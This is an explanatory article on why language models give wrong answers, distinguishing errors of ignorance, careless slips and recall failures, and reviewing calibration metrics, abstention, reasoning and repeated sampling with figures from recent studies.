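# Ignorance, Carelessness and Abstention: What Training Signals Teach Language Models About Their Own Errors

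## What are errors of ignorance, careless errors, calibration and abstention?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Some of its answers to questions are wrong, and errors with different causes need different fixes. In most training and testing, however, a grader compares the answer with a key and marks it right or wrong without considering the cause.

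For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it invented three dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. A model that counts letters correctly nineteen times in twenty might also miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answer 2. The grader would give both kinds of wrong answer a score of zero.

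The wrong answer alone does not show what caused it. Kalai and colleagues also put the DEEPSEEK question to DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The model never got the count right when it had to answer without commentary, so this was not a lapse. They attribute the failure to a poor fit between model and task, and point out that language models process words in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, counts letters reliably, so the same "2" from R1 would be a lapse.

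### Kinds of error

An *error of ignorance* is a wrong answer to a question whose answer the model has not stored and cannot work out. A wrong birthday is a clear example, because nothing else about a person implies the date. If the date was not in the training data, the model can only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A *careless error*, or slip, is a wrong answer on a task that the same model usually gets right. The term comes from the classroom and implies nothing about a model's attention or effort. Teachers distinguished careless errors from ignorance long before language models existed. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (Yang and Li, 2026) adapts a 2015 scheme of student errors that already separated a "mental typo" from a "knowledge gap". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects examples in which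 a model derives the right result step by step and then writes down a different one.

A *recall failure* falls between an error of ignorance and a careless error. The model answers wrongly even though it has stored the fact and produces it in other contexts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) illustrates this with the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. From the outside this looks like ignorance, because the model can fail every time the question is asked in that direction.

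These categories have no sharp boundaries. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) describe a model's knowledge as a spectrum, from no association between question and answer to a strong one. They drew six answers to each question and labelled the model as lacking the knowledge if none were right and as having it if all six were. They did not label the cases in between. A model that gives the right birthday in four tries out of ten has stored something, but whether its six misses count as ignorance or as slips depends on where one sets the threshold. The word "usually" in the definition of a slip implies such a threshold. Under Calderon and colleagues' threshold, a model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

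### Three sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty about an answer can come from randomness in the world, from the model's lack of knowledge, or from how the model picks its words.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each outcome a 50% chance in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word (it means "head"), but more study would not improve the forecast of the coin. Statisticians call uncertainty like the coin's *aleatoric*, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty that more information would remove *epistemic*.

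Language models add randomness of their own. Most systems choose each piece of text by a random draw that favors more probable options, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, note that a model could name Glasgow instead of Edinburgh as Scotland's capital through such a draw alone. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, found a real case. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoon. When it always picked the most probable text, the model correctly answered John Astin, but with random draws it sometimes answered Ted Cassidy.

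Lowering the temperature can make a model wrong less often without changing its stored knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives Astin a probability of 0.9 and Cassidy 0.1. At temperature 1 it is wrong one time in ten. Temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the values are 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling, so the model is wrong about one time in eighty.

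A model's answers can vary because it doesn't know a fact, not only because it slipped, and consistent answers don't prove that it knows. The three birthdays varied because the model didn't know the date. The same Gemma model consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, while the answer key has *The Kentuckian*. Taparia and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the fact, or that "first movie" is ambiguous.

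Researchers disagree about where the borders lie. Where the division above lists chance in the world, Taparia and colleagues list ambiguity in the question. Herbold and Lemmerich count random draws as aleatoric, then drop the aleatoric-epistemic distinction because it is often unclear, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way view contains contradictions. Part of the problem is that the word "reducible" is, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede, unclear on closer inspection, because what counts as reducible depends on what extra information one allows. A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text is easy to find in a register, but it is effectively random to a model that has only that text to learn from.

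### Two stages of training, and what a gradient is

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model reads an enormous body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which may be a word or a fragment of one. The *cross-entropy loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

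*Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example conversations, often with the same loss. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. With a *right-or-wrong reward*, the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know".

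Both stages change the model using gradients. A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, often billions of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* for a single example lists how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter increased. Training then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss or raises the expected reward. An example affects the model only through its gradient. When the invented birthday and the miscounted letter both score 0, the score doesn't indicate what caused either error.

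### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if, at each level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right equals that confidence, so P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The table applies this definition to 300 imaginary answers from each of two models.

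| Confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 90 |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of a model's "confidence": the probability it assigns to its own text, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not. Developers seldom publish calibration results for any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

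Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so it helps more with the birthday example than with the letter-counting one. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would give any date it named a confidence of about 0.3%, so readers would know the date was a guess. A letter-counter that is right nineteen times in twenty is calibrated if it reports 95% confidence every time, but then its wrong answer of "2" for DEEPSEEK gets the same confidence as its correct counts. To flag that error, the model would have to base its confidence on something in the particular answer, such as a mismatch between its working and its result.

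### Scoring a stated confidence

The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share right in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The overconfident model in the table has gaps of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, so its ECE is 0.10. The calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

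However, a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibrated model gets 225 of 300 answers right, or 75%. If it reported 75% confidence on every question, its ECE would still be 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn of this problem, as does *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

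The *Brier score* also reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the reported confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The calibrated model in the table scores 0.153 and the overconfident one 0.198. The model that reports 75% throughout scores 0.188, even though it gives the same answers as the calibrated model.

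The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system". In a worked example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19, while someone who put the chance of rain at 30% each time would have scored 0.42. (Brier's version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale above.)

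What protects the score from gaming is that it is a *proper scoring rule*. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance of being right is *q* and the model reports *p*, the expected score is

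*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*. With *q* = 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.21, while a report of 1 receives 0.30.

This no longer holds if the penalty is the plain distance |*p* − *y*| instead of the squared gap. At *q* = 0.7, the expected penalty is then 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which falls steadily as *p* rises. It is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for false certainty (*p* = 1), so the rule rewards exaggeration. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining is strictly proper, whereas a right-or-wrong reward does not depend on confidence.

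Even a strictly proper scoring rule scores only the stated probability, so 50% on a coin flip and 50% on *kichwa* have the same expected Brier score, 0.25.

### Abstention and other remedies

*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". *Coverage* is the share of questions a model answers, and *risk* is its error rate on those questions. If the calibrated model in the table withholds every answer below 80% confidence, coverage falls from 100% to 67% and risk falls from 25% to 12.5%. Under the same rule, the overconfident model's reported confidence implies a risk of 12.5%, but its actual risk is 22.5%.

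When the model doesn't know a birthday, abstaining is reasonable and looking the date up is better, since asking again yields another guess. When it miscounts letters, it makes more sense to check the work or try again. Abstaining would discard an answer that is right 95% of the time, and Kalai and colleagues note that search is of little use for letter-counting. If attempts fail independently, taking the majority answer of three raises accuracy from 95% to 99.3%. The gain is smaller when the errors share a cause.

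Simhi and colleagues tested how much the remedies differ, using three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers to questions that a model had never got right in six tries, and to questions that it had got right all six times but got wrong when they altered the prompt. Adding an instruction to be entirely factual and precise corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, depending on the model and the set-up, but never more than 3.2% of the others. Some of the altered prompts contained deliberately false examples, so part of the larger effect may only have come from counteracting those examples. The small effect on the other group is easier to interpret, because an instruction to be accurate doesn't supply facts the model lacks.

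## Did the model lack the fact or fail to recall it?

Researchers cannot look up a fact in a model's parameters as they would in a database, so they mostly infer what a model has stored from how it answers. If the model gives the right answer under some conditions but not others, it has the fact but sometimes fails to recall it. If it never gives the right answer, it probably lacks the fact, but researchers cannot be sure because they cannot try every prompt.

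### Errors on facts the model can produce

Simhi and colleagues start with their six-answer test, which counts a model as knowing a fact if all six answers are right and as lacking it if none are. The questions come from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each prompt contains three solved examples and a question. The model answers once with the most probable text and five times with random draws at temperature 0.5. A program cuts each answer off after five tokens and checks whether it contains the exact wording of the reference answer.

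The next step is to try to provoke errors on the known facts with four altered prompts. One is a request for truthful, exact answers. Another is a plea for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother. A third, written with typing errors, describes a student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. The last contains three solved examples with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France. The three models got 4% to 24% of their known facts wrong, depending on the model, the collection and the prompt. Mistral 7B, for instance, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when asked for truthful answers.

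On TriviaQA, Mistral knew 15,493 of the facts and lacked 7,650. It made 765 errors on known facts (4.9%) when asked for truthful answers and 2,841 (18.3%) when given the false examples. Even with the false examples, most wrong answers came from missing facts. Simhi and colleagues tested whether their instruction to be factual and precise would correct up to 500 errors of each kind, then repeated the test with a reworded version. The table shows the share of Mistral's TriviaQA errors that each wording corrected.

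| Altered prompt | Known facts, first wording | Known facts, second wording | Missing facts, first wording | Missing facts, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for truthful answers | 27.4% | 24.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Character's plea | 27.8% | 17.4% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Bob's test | 20.0% | 18.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| False examples | 49.2% | 18.2% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

The gap between known and missing facts persisted after the rewording, but the size of the repair was less stable, falling from 49.2% to 18.2% in the last row. In the first row, the altered prompt had already asked for accuracy, so repeating the request probably wasn't what corrected the answers. More likely, any change of wording changes some answers. The model had made these errors under a single prompt, on questions it otherwise got right, so any new prompt would return some of them to the usual answer. When the model lacks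 the fact, it has no usual right answer to return to. The experiment is therefore better evidence for sorting errors into known and missing facts than for using the instruction as a remedy.

In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) checked the sorting with a different method, *steering*, which alters the numbers inside a model while it computes an answer. Steering can change which stored fact the model gives but cannot add one. It reduced errors on known facts by as much as 22% and errors on missing facts by less than 8%. Because it corrected some errors on missing facts, either some corrections were lucky or the six-answer test had labelled some stored facts as missing.

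### A separate test for storage

Simhi and colleagues' method finds facts that a model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong. It cannot find facts that the model has stored but never produces when asked, because these score zero out of six. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to catch these cases. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to discard ambiguous ones.

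One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The ten questions fall into three sets:

- Two tasks test storage. In one, the model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it gets much the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name.
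- Four questions test recall without the article text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each once in the article's wording and once in everyday language.
- Four multiple-choice versions of the recall questions test whether the model recognises the answer.

Each of 13 models answered every question eight times, and an AI grader marked the answers. A model passed a question if more than half of its answers were right. Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks, and *known* if it passes all four recall questions. They ran the recall questions with and without *thinking*, the text a model writes before it answers. They ran the storage tasks only without thinking, so that the model could not work out the answer from other facts.

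The combinations give five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models at the time and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
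| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it, so most of their failures on the test were failures of recall. Small models more often lacked the fact. Within the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

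Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% from the most-viewed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions. However, eliminating wrong options may explain part of this result. For example, the wrong options for the Love and Money question include Friends Again, which the question itself rules out.

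The definitions also make recall failures common, because a fact needs only one pass out of two to count as "encoded" but four out of four to count as "known". A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each recall question would know only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of its encoded facts, which puts its recall failures at 35%. Counting only questions in the article's order lowers that to 17%. Calderon and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that knowledge of a fact should not depend on how someone asks for it. That is reasonable, but stricter than the standard most people apply to each other.

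### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. This is better evidence than the corrective prompt provides that missing facts and failed recall need different remedies, because a separate test had identified the encoded facts. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

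Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps a model answer questions that require no working out. One is that the extra computation seems to help even when the text has no useful content. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, although very long filler made results worse again.

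Real reasoning did better than filler. It often listed related facts, and these seem to have prompted the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model only a short list of such facts, excluding any that gave the answer away, they recovered most of the gain. But the model can invent some of these facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts led to wrong answers more often.

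A model's default way of thinking isn't necessarily the best one for recalling facts. The 2026 paper *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that an explicit instruction to think step by step improved recall in four reasoning models, and that reinforcement learning can teach models to search their memory better.

### Longer reasoning on unknown facts

Thinking helps much less when a model rarely or never produces the fact. For *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They asked for each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise. Depending on the model and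 language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

One of the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, has a setting for how long it reasons. On a subset of 150,001 facts, Aijaz and colleagues measured what each setting bought:

| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known facts, Arabic | Known facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

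With twenty times as much reasoning, about 5% more of the Arabic facts and fewer than 2% more of the English ones counted as known. The high-effort results are probably too favourable because they exclude about 16% of the records, which were invalid mostly because the reasoning reached its length limit.

At every setting, more than 99% of the reasoning tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This is partly true by definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if most answers to it are wrong. Comparing reasoning length on unknown and known facts is more informative. In its normal mode, gpt-oss-120B wrote an average of 412 reasoning tokens on unknown Arabic facts and 210 on known ones. Gemma 4 12B showed a similar pattern, while Qwen3.6 wrote about the same amount on both.

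Aijaz and colleagues recommend looking unknown facts up instead. In a simulation, Gemma 4 12B answered an Arabic question directly only if a first trial answer had been right. Confident wrong answers fell from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while accuracy fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%. Sending the other questions to a perfect search tool raised accuracy to 87%. These results are best cases, because a system in real use has no answer key for checking its trial answer, and no search tool is perfect.

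These results look like the opposite of WikiProfile's, although both sets of facts come from Wikipedia. The choice of facts explains some of the difference. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably stored, so that they could test small models too, whereas Aijaz and colleagues, whose models were also weaker than GPT-5 and Gemini 3, deliberately chose a hard case. The tests differ too, because the Arab-culture study asked questions without supplying the surrounding article. If a model could complete the article but not answer the question, the fact would count as a recall failure in WikiProfile but as unknown in the Arab-culture study.

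Aijaz and colleagues argue that most of the unknown facts really are missing, because the models never answered 91–98% of them correctly in eight tries. Different models also lack largely the same facts, as one would expect if their training texts share a gap. Any two models from different families had 75–91% of their combined unknown facts in common. But much of that overlap follows from how many facts each model lacks. Two models that each lacked a random 90% of the facts would have 82% of their combined unknown facts in common. Aijaz and colleagues leave open whether the cause is a "storage gap or irrecoverable extraction".

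### How far the labels can be trusted

Eight failures are weak evidence that a fact is missing. A model with a 2% chance of producing the right answer on each try will fail eight times in a row 85% of the time (0.98⁸). Even 128 failures don't prove that the fact is missing. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models with a right-or-wrong reward on trivia questions, then tested them on questions about other facts. For each test question that a model had got wrong before training, they counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples. Training corrected about 52% of the errors where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6–13% of those where it had never appeared.

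The training had not covered those facts, so the models must have stored at least some of them, though some of the corrected answers may just be better guesses. But the training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a set of harder questions that the models answered correctly only 4–5% of the time.

Hints can also uncover stored facts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them finish. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But the first token can also help a model guess an answer it didn't know, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris.

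Sok and colleagues tested for this by comparing the correct start with a wrong start of the same type to which the model gave about the same probability. They used questions where the correct start was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This suggests some stored knowledge, but the margin is too small to show that most of the corrected errors were recall failures.

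Strict grading can make correct answers look like recall failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered correctly before further training but was marked wrong on afterwards. The grading required an exact match with the answer key. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the answer's format or length, not its content. Simhi and colleagues also required the exact wording, within five tokens, so some of the errors they counted may have the same cause. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI grader that accepts other wordings.

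The choice of prompt and threshold affects the labels of single facts more than the overall results. Simhi and colleagues compared eight versions of their knowledge test, with different temperatures, examples and numbers of answers. On average, any two versions gave the same label to about 93% of questions, but agreement fell to about 80% when they left out the solved examples. Calderon and colleagues raised their pass mark as high as 99% and still found that the strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, although more of those facts then counted as recall failures. Labels for facts between known and unknown are unreliable. When Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh answers for 5,004 facts, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the "weak" ones did.

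WikiProfile's results may also not carry over to facts outside Wikipedia. Developers probably include Wikipedia in their training data, which gives models text to reproduce in the storage test. For a fact from a company's files or a local newspaper, the training data may contain no such text. The finding that the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts applies only to fairly prominent facts in an encyclopedia.

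### Is a recall failure careless?

A slip is an error on a task the model usually gets right, so whether an error is a slip depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to supply a fact, a model that can say where Oasis first played has the ability but fails to use it when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. If the task is to answer that one question, a model that fails eight times out of eight lacks the ability, so its error is not a slip.

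One argument for counting recall failures as careless is that the model needs no new information to correct them, and often a little thinking is enough. Simhi and colleagues draw the line this way, putting every error on a known fact in one class. The opposing argument is that a recall error can recur as consistently as one caused by ignorance. When a model miscounts letters one time in twenty, asking again usually helps. By contrast, Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers to each trivia question and gained little, because voting cannot select the right answer when a wrong one is more common.

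Whether thinking helps is a sensible test for separating careless errors from ignorance. GPT-5 could recall 21.5% of the WikiProfile facts only with thinking. If it gets one of those wrong without thinking, it is like a student who would have answered correctly after pausing for a minute. It could not recall another 12.2% of the facts even with thinking. Calling those errors careless would suggest that more care would have prevented them, and on this test it did not. For the user, such a fact might as well be missing from the model, which should abstain or look it up. A right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish facts the model can't recall from facts it lacks either, since both score zero every time.

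## How often do models slip on tasks they can do?

Many errors happen when a model miscounts, misreads a picture or copies its own result wrongly, rather than when it fails to recall a fact it has stored. To measure such slips, researchers have to set tasks that the model can do and repeat each one several times.

### Easy questions, asked six times

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote the 544 questions of *Humanity's First Exam* for this purpose. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 228 text-only questions include sorting lists and reversing strings.

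The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill. Four people tried each original without tools, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three of them solved it. On the originals that stayed, individual people were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute per question.

Eighteen models then answered every question six times, also without tools. The table shows nine of them, each at its highest tested reasoning effort.

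| Model | Wrong answers | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.0% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.9% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.1% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.9% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
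| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14.3% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Across all 18 models, 9.4% of tries ended in a wrong answer. The rate on everyday questions is probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of mostly older models had gotten wrong. The last three columns also count refusals and cut-off answers as failures, which mainly lowers the scores of the Claude models.

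### How many of these errors are slips?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since the top models got at least one answer right in nearly every family. But each family allows 16 tries spread over four different questions, so a model could fail one of the questions every time and still pass.

The results for single questions are more mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra is right on 97.8% of single tries and reaches only 97.9% with four tries, so nearly all its errors here recur and don't count as slips. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rises from 68.7% to 83.6% with four tries, so about half its errors or more were on questions it sometimes solves. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right on some tries.

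More of the errors count as slips if the task is defined as the skill that a family of questions tests. For the 12 best models, in 61–85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed only one question and solved the other three on all six tries. However, different models often failed the same question. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models did. Random lapses would not line up like that, so that question was probably hard for models even though it tested the same skill as the others.

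Extra reasoning corrected many errors in text and symbol tasks but few in vision tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon answered correctly on all 16 tries in 55.1% of the mathematical and symbolic families at low effort and in 97.5% at high effort. In the vision families, the figure rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If an error counts as careless when more thinking fixes it, most of the symbolic errors were careless and most of the visual ones were not. An AI judge attributed 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception.

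GPT-6.2 Astra's results show the same division. Increasing its reasoning effort from low to the highest setting raised its single-try accuracy from 94.9% to 97.8%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries stayed at 97.9%. The added reasoning removed almost exactly the errors that retrying would have removed.

### Near misses and miswritten results

The judge, Claude Fable 5.2, read one failed response for each of the 1,492 pairs of a model and a question it had got wrong. In 40% of the pairs, the answer was a near miss, meaning it was off by one or had a single wrong element. Of the 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses.

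The clearest slips came in simple text procedures, such as editing a string by a rule. The judge found 132 failures of this kind, 111 of them from five small, fast models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so neither ignorance nor inability explains the error.

A near miss is weaker evidence of a slip, because the model may make the same error every time. For instance, it may always count eight keys on a ring of seven because two of them overlap.

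Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not have people validate them. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, relabelled all the pairs and agreed with the first on the main cause in 84% of them, but it counted only 32% as near misses. The two judges could also make the same mistakes, and both were among the models being tested. The count of miswritten results depends less on interpretation than the other labels do, because the right result and the wrong answer both appear in the response.

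### Technical faults on reasoning tests

Harder tests also produce errors that look like slips. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 data sets. They attribute about 44% of the errors on three demanding benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH) to technical faults rather than weak reasoning. The largest groups on these benchmarks were:

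| Label | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 35% |
| Computation | 22% |
| Incorrect identification | 12% |
| Missing required element | 8% |
| Misread specification | 6% |
| Counting | 5% |
| Wrong option selected | 4% |
| Factual error | 3% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues name computation, omission and counting as examples of technical faults. These add up to 35%, so the 44% must also include some smaller groups.

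Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was asked to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 and wrote out all three orders, but gave only one of them in its final answer, which looks like a slip. In another case, a model applied a formula for planes in general position to nine planes that were not in general position, and counted 166 regions of space instead of 48. This was labeled a "computation error", but the model may not have understood when the formula applies.

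An open model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled each wrong answer by comparing it with the reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models, then naming the first major error. A second model accepted about 91% of its explanations, though approving an explanation is easier than finding the right one. A harder test was to reword the instructions and compare the resulting labels. In a manual check of 100 pairs of labels produced with different wordings, the two labels named different errors in 25 pairs.

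The labels also probably understate ignorance. Human annotators attributed 35% of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro to a lack of specific knowledge, while only 3% of the errors in the table are labelled "factual error". The figures aren't directly comparable, since the table also covers two other benchmarks and many other models, but some errors caused by missing knowledge may be labelled "incorrect identification" or "logical reasoning".

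A label based on one response cannot show that the model usually gets such a task right, so the 44% is best read as the share of errors that might be slips.

### Repeated sampling as a test for slips

Asking the same question again tests this directly. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and that its tries are independent. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

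Taking the majority answer from five samples, a method known as *self-consistency*, raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. If the model has instead learned something false and repeats it every time, the majority answer will be wrong no matter how many samples are taken.

Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the wrong answers match each other. If a model is right on 40% of tries and its wrong answers are all the same, taking a vote of five lowers accuracy to 32%. If the wrong answers all differ, two right answers are enough to win the vote, and accuracy rises to 66%.

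*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy for small models on hard science questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for another.

Strong models often make few errors that a majority vote over repeated answers can correct. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on 77 questions from the American law-school admission test, asking each question five times. The majority answer scored no better than the first answer for three of the models, including GPT-5 at 97.4%, and corrected two of Claude Opus 4's answers. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers. Small models gained 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points, but for one of them, voting corrected 98 first answers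 and replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

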